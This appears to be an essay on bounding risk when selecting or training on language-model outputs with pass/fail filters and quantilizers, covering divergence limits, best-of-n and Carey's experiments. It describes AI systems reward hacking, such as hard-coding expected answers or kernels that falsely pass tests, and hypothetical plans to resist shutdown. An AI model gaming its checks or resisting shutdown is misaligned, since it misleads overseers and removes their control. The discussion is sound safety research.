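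If the instruction raises a group of answers from 1% of the passes to 50%, the formula allows up to 3.2 nats of additional divergence, and the actual figure is 1.6. If the instruction raised every passing answer by the same factor, V would be zero and the target would be unchanged. A higher pass rate therefore doesn't show that the instruction left the target unchanged.

Training reduced the models' harmful responses but did not eliminate them, even though every training example had passed the guard. The share of harmful responses from Qwen3-0.6B on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 68% to 40%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell from 45% to 44%.

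### Repeated rounds and new tasks

Developers often repeat the process, using each trained model to produce the next set of examples. If the verifier is exact and the model fits the filtered distribution perfectly, a second round with the same verifier and the same requests has no effect. Everything the model writes already passes, so the new pass rate is 1 and the additional divergence is −ln 1, or zero. (A noisy verifier is different, because each repetition favors the outputs that pass most reliably.)

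Variety can disappear even if the verifier is exact, because each round uses a finite sample. Suppose a developer collects 100 passing programs per round and the next model copies their proportions exactly. A program that makes up 1% of the passes has a 37% chance of being missing from the first collection, after which it can't return. The expected chance that two randomly drawn passing programs differ falls by 1% per round, so it halves after about 69 rounds. Biologists call this genetic drift. A real model gives some probability to programs it hasn't seen, which slows the loss, and a developer can slow it further by drawing larger samples or including examples from the original model.

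New tests in each round add selection in the usual way, but new requests are harder to account for. Training changes parameters that the model uses for everything it writes, so training on one task affects its work on others. A developer who trains a model on 10,000 problems often wants this, so that the model does better on problems it hasn't seen. But a model that learns to hard-code expected answers in sorting programs might also do so in accounting programs, where nobody ran a test during training. The pass rate for sorting programs does not measure any such change in the accounting programs, and the filter bound does not limit it.

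A participant in an online forum discussion raised a related objection to treating training as conditioning. Conditioning selects among complete outputs from a fixed generator, so it preserves the correlations between features of the generator's passing outputs. Training changes the generator's parameters, which can break those correlations. Suppose that 90% of the model's passing programs with detailed comments also handle malformed records correctly. Filtering leaves that figure at 90%, so detailed comments remain useful evidence that a passing program handles such records correctly. Training might teach the model to write detailed comments whether or not the program does so, and a programmer who had learned to trust those comments could then be misled.

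The correlations depend on how the trained model reaches passing outputs. The filtered distribution's closeness to the base distribution offers no protection here, because it describes only the training target. The programmer can test the correlations directly by comparing passing drafts from the original and trained models.

### What to measure after training

To estimate how far training has moved the model, the programmer should sample outputs from the trained model on requests she kept out of training. For each output, she subtracts its log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the trained model. The average difference estimates KL(trained‖base). As with the pass rate, she should calculate it separately for each kind of request.

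This figure is more useful when she compares it with the least divergence that could produce the new pass rate. Let b₁ and b₀ be the trained model's distributions over passing and failing outputs, and a₀ the original model's distribution over failing outputs. The total divergence is then

m ln(m/A) + (1 − m) ln( (1 − m)/(1 − A) ) + m KL(b₁‖f) + (1 − m) KL(b₀‖a₀)

The first two terms are the minimum divergence needed to raise the pass rate from A to m. The other two measure changes in relative probabilities within the passing outputs and within the failing outputs. Raising the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.95 requires at least 1.34 nats. If the measured divergence were 6 nats, about 4.7 of them would come from changes that filtering would not have made. If the model reasons before it answers, some of this may reflect different reasoning that leads to the same programs.

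Sampling from the original model instead gives KL(base‖trained), which Shenfeld and colleagues found to be the better predictor of forgetting. It is also more sensitive to programs the trained model has stopped writing. In Dymetman's example, KL(f‖trained) rose to about 6.3 nats as the model collapsed.

Both figures are averages, so the programmer should also check the largest log ratio in her sample, although outputs she hasn't seen may have larger ones.

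To measure variety, she should collect the same number of passing programs from the original and trained models and compare how many different approaches each set contains. Counting distinct texts can overstate variety, since a model can write the same algorithm with different variable names. She should also compare pass@k at the largest number of attempts she might use, and list the requests that only the original model solved.

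Finally, she needs to examine behaviour outside the trained tasks. Standard benchmarks can show whether the model has lost earlier abilities, but an average score is a poor guide to rare harms. She should also give the model requests that have no tests and requests where it could tamper with the tests, then have reviewers read the drafts before any are filtered out. If none of the drafts is catastrophic, the rule of three gives a new limit on the trained model's base risk for that kind of request.

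## Combining a filter with quantilization

A pass/fail filter returns a typical passing program, whether or not the model has had further training. A programmer who also wants speed could pick the fastest draft that passes, but then her selection has no fixed limit. A quantilizer lets her favor speed while still limiting the probability multiplier. The limit for a filter and a quantilizer together is the product of their separate limits.

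### Taylor's two results

Taylor proved that a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times as high.

The other result is that no rule with the same protection gets a higher average score. Suppose the programmer doesn't know which outputs are costly, so she wants a rule that keeps the expected cost within 10 times the base for every possible cost function. If a rule made some program 15 times as likely, it would break this limit for a cost function that assigns a cost only to that program. So the multiplier must be at most 10 for every output. Under that restriction, the 0.1-quantilizer gets the highest average score, for the same reason that a pass mark is the best choice under a fixed multiplier.

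Sriraman and Block prove a matching result for language models. Among all rules with a multiplier of at most M, drawing from the top 1/M has the highest win rate, measured by the proxy score.

Taylor's second result assumes complete ignorance about which outputs are harmful, but the programmer usually knows something about them. She has no use for a program that fails its tests, however fast it is. The tests may also reject some dangerous programs that a ranking by speed would keep. A filter lets her use this knowledge, while the quantilizer limits the harm from dangerous programs that pass the tests.

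### When a quantilizer is a filter

Suppose the score is just the test result, 1 or 0, and one draft in five passes. A 0.1-quantilizer selects from the top tenth of drafts, but twice that many share the top score, so the result depends on how it breaks the tie.

The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the probability among outputs tied at the cutoff in proportion to their base probabilities. Every passing draft then becomes five times as likely as before, just as it does under the filter. The result is the same for any q at or below the pass rate A, because all passing drafts have the same score.

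If q is greater than A, the passing drafts can't fill the top fraction, and failing drafts make up the rest. The chance of getting a pass is

A / q

With A = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the programmer gets a passing draft 40% of the time. The multiplier is only 2, but she would have to test the draft again before using it.

Other ways of breaking ties can make the selection much stronger. Carey allows tied outputs to appear in any order. If the programmer sorted them alphabetically and set q to 0.01, she would draw only from the alphabetically first 5% of passing programs, and the multiplier would be 100 instead of 5. Taylor's limit of 1/q still holds, but the filter's tighter limit of 1/A does not. Sriraman and Block avoid this by breaking ties with a random number assigned to each sampled draft. Drafts with identical text still need separate numbers, because otherwise common programs would lose their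 advantage over rare ones.

### Three ways to combine them

The programmer can filter first and then take the top fraction q of the passing drafts by speed. The filter makes each passing draft 1/A times as likely, and the quantilizer makes the fastest of those up to 1/q times as likely again. The multiplier is therefore

1 / (A q)

With A = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the multiplier is 200. The divergence is ln 200, or 5.3 nats, with 3.0 from the filter and 2.3 from the quantilizer. If one in a million programs the model drafts deletes a file, at most 1 in 5,000 of the selected programs will do so.

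In practice, she would set a speed threshold that the fastest tenth of passing drafts meet, then request new drafts until one passes the tests and meets the threshold. This takes 200 drafts on average.

She could instead take the fastest fraction q of all drafts and then run the tests on those. If A_q is the pass rate within the fastest fraction, the multiplier is

1 / (q A_q)

The multiplier depends on how speed and correctness are related. If they are independent, A_q equals A and the multiplier is again 200. If careful design makes programs both fast and correct, fast drafts pass more often and the multiplier is lower. If the fastest drafts are fast because they skip records, few of them pass and the multiplier is higher. The table keeps the overall pass rate at 0.05 and q at 0.1.

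| Pass rate in the fastest tenth | Multiplier | Limit on a one-in-a-million risk | Passing drafts she selects from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | All of them |
| 0.2 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 | The fastest 40% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1 in 5,000 | The fastest 10% |
| 0.005 | 2,000 | 1 in 500 | The fastest 1% |

In the first row, every passing draft is already in the fastest tenth, so the speed requirement rules out no more drafts and the multiplier is the same as with the filter alone. If no draft in the fastest tenth passed, she would never get a program.

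Under either method, she accepts drafts that pass the tests and are faster than a threshold speed. The methods differ only in whether she sets that threshold using the passing drafts or all drafts. Once the threshold is set, she can run the two checks in either order and get the same distribution, so she should start with the one that takes less compute. If she set the threshold using passing drafts, she can calculate the multiplier from A and q. Otherwise, she has to measure how often drafts meet both requirements.

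In a third method, the programmer ranks all the drafts in one list, with passing drafts ordered by speed and every failing draft below them, and draws from the top fraction Q of the list. The multiplier is at most 1/Q, however hard the request is. With Q = 0.005 and a pass rate of 0.05, this is the same as filtering and then drawing from the fastest tenth of the passing drafts, but the two methods differ at other pass rates.

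| Pass rate | Multiplier if she filters and takes the fastest tenth | Multiplier with one ranking and Q = 0.005 | What one ranking returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 200 | One of the fastest 1% of passing drafts |
| 0.05 | 200 | 200 | One of the fastest 10% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 200 | One of the fastest 50% |
| 0.002 | 5,000 | 200 | Any passing draft 40% of the time, otherwise a failure |

If she uses one ranking, she sets the limit on risk in advance and gets less speed on harder requests. If she filters first and then always takes the fastest tenth of what passes, she keeps the same relative speed, but the risk rises as requests get harder.

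She can also do this with a batch. She draws 2,000 drafts, ranks them with the failures at the bottom, and picks one of the top ten at random. The limit of 200 is then exact, by Sriraman and Block's argument. If only four drafts pass, six of the top ten will be failures. If she then picks only among the four that pass, each has a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 10, which can raise the multiplier above 200.

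To stay within the limit, she has to return nothing whenever the random pick fails. The chance that a request ends with a file-deleting program is then still at most 200 times the base risk. The share of file-deleting programs among those she receives can be higher. In the table's last row, she receives a program only 40% of the time, so the multiplier for that share is 500. She therefore has to decide whether her budget applies to each request or to each program she receives.

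### Taking the fastest program that passes

Many people would use the simpler procedure of generating a batch, discarding the failures and keeping the fastest remaining draft. This is best-of-n among the passing drafts, and the limit on selection now depends on the batch size.

With 200 drafts and a pass rate of 0.05, about ten drafts pass. No program can become more than 200 times as likely as before, so this procedure is no riskier by that measure than filtering and taking the fastest tenth. With 20,000 drafts, the limit rises to 20,000, and a one-in-a-million program could be selected up to 2% of the time. A quantilizer with the same number of drafts would keep the limit at 200, because it would draw from the top 100. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n in general.

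The programmer gets the same result if she sorts the drafts from fastest to slowest and stops at the first one that passes. This always gives her the fastest passing draft, though stopping at the first acceptable one may look like satisficing.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the harm this can do. A generator has three outputs, and the score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

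| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks like a good guide among ordinary outputs because it ranks the first output above the second and the third is rare, but a maximizer always returns the third. Suppose all three outputs pass the programmer's tests. An ordinary draw has an average acceptability of 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns the third output 4% of the time and the first 96%, for an average of 0.88. The average falls to 0.80 with q = 0.1 and to 0.4 with q = 0.02, the same as for the maximizer.

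As q falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the average score rises and true acceptability falls, a pattern that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls reward hacking. A quantilizer can therefore fail in the same way if q is too small. Its advantage is that the programmer chooses q, and drawing more samples doesn't lower it.

One forum post proposed a variant that draws from all outputs scoring within a set percentage of the best possible score. This variant has no fixed multiplier, because very few outputs may score that close to the best. In the example, a 3% cutoff would return the third output every time, since the first output's score is just over 3% lower.

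### Dividing the budget between tests and speed

Suppose the programmer will tolerate a file-deleting program once in 5,000 selections, and the base risk is one in a million. Selection can then multiply the risk by at most 200, so A × q must be at least 0.005. If she makes the tests stricter, A falls and she has to choose from a larger fraction of the passing drafts. If A falls below 0.005, the tests alone could multiply the risk by more than 200.

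Halving A uses as much of the budget as halving q, so she should compare what she would gain from each. If speeds are normally distributed, choosing from the fastest half of the passing drafts instead of all of them raises the average speed by 0.80 standard deviations. Halving q again adds 0.47, and a third halving adds 0.38. The gain from a stricter test depends on which drafts it removes.

For example, suppose 4% of drafts are correct and all of them pass the basic test suite, as do another 1% that are wrong. Hidden tests would catch 90% of the wrong programs that pass. A style rule would reject 75% of the remaining programs, whether correct or not. The table shows what a budget of 200 allows in each case. Average speed is in standard deviations above the mean for passing programs, assuming speed is normally distributed. The last column gives the worst case, in which wrong programs are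 the fastest.

| Checks | Pass rate | Correct among all passes | Fraction q she can take | Average speed | Most that could be wrong after selecting for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | 0.05 | 80% | 10% | 1.75 | 100% |
| Basic and hidden tests | 0.041 | 98% | 12% | 1.66 | 20% |
| Basic and hidden tests, and the style rule | 0.010 | 98% | 49% | 0.82 | 5% |

The hidden tests are worth using. They remove few drafts, so they use little of the budget, and the programmer gives up only 0.09 standard deviations of speed. The style rule uses up a factor of four in the budget and halves the gain in speed. It lowers the worst-case share of wrong programs only because the programmer then selects less by speed.

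The last column is 200 times the probability that an ordinary draft is wrong but passes, capped at 100%. Selecting for speed can concentrate false passes, as it did with the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels. With the basic tests alone, 80% of passing programs are correct, but the fastest tenth could all be wrong. A programmer who suspects that her score rewards cheating should therefore improve the tests before she lowers q. Her audit should also cover programs selected for speed.

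### What experiments have found

Carey tested quantilization in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the true goal. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the score measured how far right the car was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, and the true goal was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can earn points indefinitely.

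Carey collected recordings of people doing each task and trained small neural networks to imitate them. The quantilizers imitated only the top-scoring fraction q of recordings, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. He compared these quantilizers with networks that imitated all the recordings and with reinforcement learning systems that maximized the score.

The maximizers all exploited the flawed score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, and the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperformed the baselines, but the maximizers were the only baseline it beat in all three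 tasks.

The theory did not predict this pattern either. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. The guarantee holds only if hidden effects have an upper limit, as they did in Video Pinball, where the penalty could never help the player.

Some of the weakness may come from the training method, because the networks learned from a limited set of recordings and only approximated the top fraction. Video Pinball had 380 recordings, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had about four games to learn from, compared with about 38 recordings for Hopper. A programmer who filters new drafts from a model avoids this problem, because she doesn't have to train a new network on the few that pass.

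More recent experiments have tested a related method, soft best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored those whose scores were too high. Softening the choice among 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every type of scoring error.

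The same work also suggests changing how the safety and task scores are combined. One way is to rank every candidate that fails the safety check below every candidate that passes. If the two scores are simply added, a very high task score can make up for poor safety. A pass/fail safety check prevents this, although the check can still be wrong.

### Training a quantilizer

Drawing hundreds of drafts for each program takes a lot of computation, so a developer might want a model that behaves like a quantilizer on the first attempt. In a discussion of risk-averse AI systems in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. The LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

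This is too pessimistic about selecting among finished outputs, which requires only a model to sample from, a score and a pass mark, but it seems fair for training. A developer could train a model on the top tenth of its drafts, but doing this three times, with new drafts each time, would allow a multiplier of 1,000 even if each round reproduced its target perfectly.

The method in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer. At each update, it limits the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, instead of limiting the KL divergence, and it derives the best policy within those limits. If the ratio could be anything from 0 to 1/q, the best policy would be a quantilizer, by Taylor's argument.

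But these limits are relative to the model before the latest update, so the increases they allow can compound as training continues. The increases can also compound within an output. If an action is a single token and each token can become 1.2 times as likely, a 100-token program can become about 80 million times as likely after one update. A developer who wants a quantilizer's guarantee has to limit how much more likely the whole output can become than it was under the original model.

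### When another rule gives a better guarantee

Even if quantilizing is the right approach, q can be too high or too low. With q too high, the programmer gets mediocre programs. With q too low, she may select mostly harmful ones. Carey's version of Taylor's theorem shows how to balance the two. Suppose hidden effects are never beneficial and ordinary drafts have an average hidden harm of k, measured in the same units as the score. A quantilizer then guarantees an average true value of at least

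(average score of the top fraction q) − k / q

For normally distributed scores, the best q depends on k as follows. Harm and guaranteed value are in standard deviations of the score, and an average draft scores 0.

| Average hidden harm of ordinary drafts | Best q | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | −0.90 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 2.72 |

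In the first row, quantilizing is hardly better than an ordinary draw, which guarantees −1. The programmer can lower q safely only if she has good evidence that ordinary drafts do little hidden harm.

Carey also proved that other rules give better guarantees under different assumptions. Suppose hidden harm can't exceed some amount c, but hidden benefits have no limit. Then the average among ordinary drafts can be good even if every fast draft does a harm of c, because a large hidden benefit in some slow drafts could offset it. The quantilizer therefore guarantees only its average score minus c. A maximizer has the same worst-case harm and a higher score, so its guarantee is better. Drawing an ordinary draft, which Carey calls imitation, guarantees the average score minus k.

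For example, suppose the best possible score is 5, c is 2 and k is 0.1. The maximizer guarantees 3, an ordinary draw guarantees −0.1, and a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees −0.25. If c is 10, the figures are −5, −0.1 and −8.2. In both cases, the quantilizer has a lower guarantee than at least one of the others. If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only an ordinary draw has any guarantee.

MIRI's announcement acknowledges a related problem: quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value, because selection can lose the benefits while keeping the harms.

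The right assumption depends on the task. A programmer who worries about deleted files can count only harms, so Taylor's assumption fits. If she keeps backups and can restore the files within minutes, the worst case may do so little harm that she should take the fastest correct program. Quantilization is most useful when the worst case would be very harmful and she has evidence that it is rare among ordinary drafts.

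*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a different objection, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful. The arithmetic partly supports this. A filter with a pass rate of 0.05 makes working programs 20 times as common and may do the same for harmful ones. But the working programs go from 5% of outputs to nearly all of them, while the harmful ones go from one in a million to at most 1 in 50,000. Many people would accept that trade-off. The trade-off gets worse as the programmer lowers q, because the share of working programs can't rise further and each extra gain in speed adds more risk.

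### Do moderate goals still cause conflict?

A participant in one online forum called quantilization a dead end, arguing that the danger comes from conflicting goals and that a system's goals can conflict dangerously with people's even if it doesn't maximize anything. A system whose goal is only a few trillion paper clips may predict that people will shut it down, and removing their ability to interfere may be the surest way to reach that goal.

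*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a more formal version of this worry. It covers systems whose choices depend on an adjustable goal, including quantilizers. The argument relies partly on counting outcomes. Suppose a system has ten possible outcomes and is switched off in only one. If we assign scores at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the system keeps running in the top-scoring outcome. Drawing from a larger top fraction doesn't change this chance, because the system keeps running in nine of the ten outcomes.

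But that quantilizer draws from a uniform base distribution, where every outcome is equally likely. In the example, 90% of ordinary draws avoid being switched off, so the base distribution is already unsafe by this standard. A language model's base distribution is far from uniform. If one in a million of the model's drafts is a plan to resist being switched off, a filter and quantilizer with a combined multiplier of 200 will choose such a plan at most once in 5,000 selections, whatever goal the score represents.

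MIRI gives the same kind of answer to the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer. If programs that delegate to a maximizer are rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely choose one.

These replies work only if dangerous plans are rare among ordinary outputs and the task is easy enough that the multiplier stays low. Another participant in the forum discussion, who was developing a different alternative to maximizing, doubted that unsafe ways of meeting a goal would be rare enough for random choice to avoid them. If half the plans that achieve a goal involve resisting shutdown, a filter that checks only whether a plan achieves the goal will return one of those plans half the time. The participant proposed using explicit safety criteria to choose among the acceptable plans.

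I think this is right for ambitious tasks, but that the safety criteria should be pass/fail. Searching for the plan with the highest safety score is maximizing again, and the search may find a plan that exploits an error in that score. A pass/fail safety check still limits the risk. If it rejects half of the plans that would otherwise qualify, the multiplier doubles from 200 to 400, so the limit on the probability of any danger it fails to detect rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. To keep the original limit, the developer can double q and accept a somewhat lower score.
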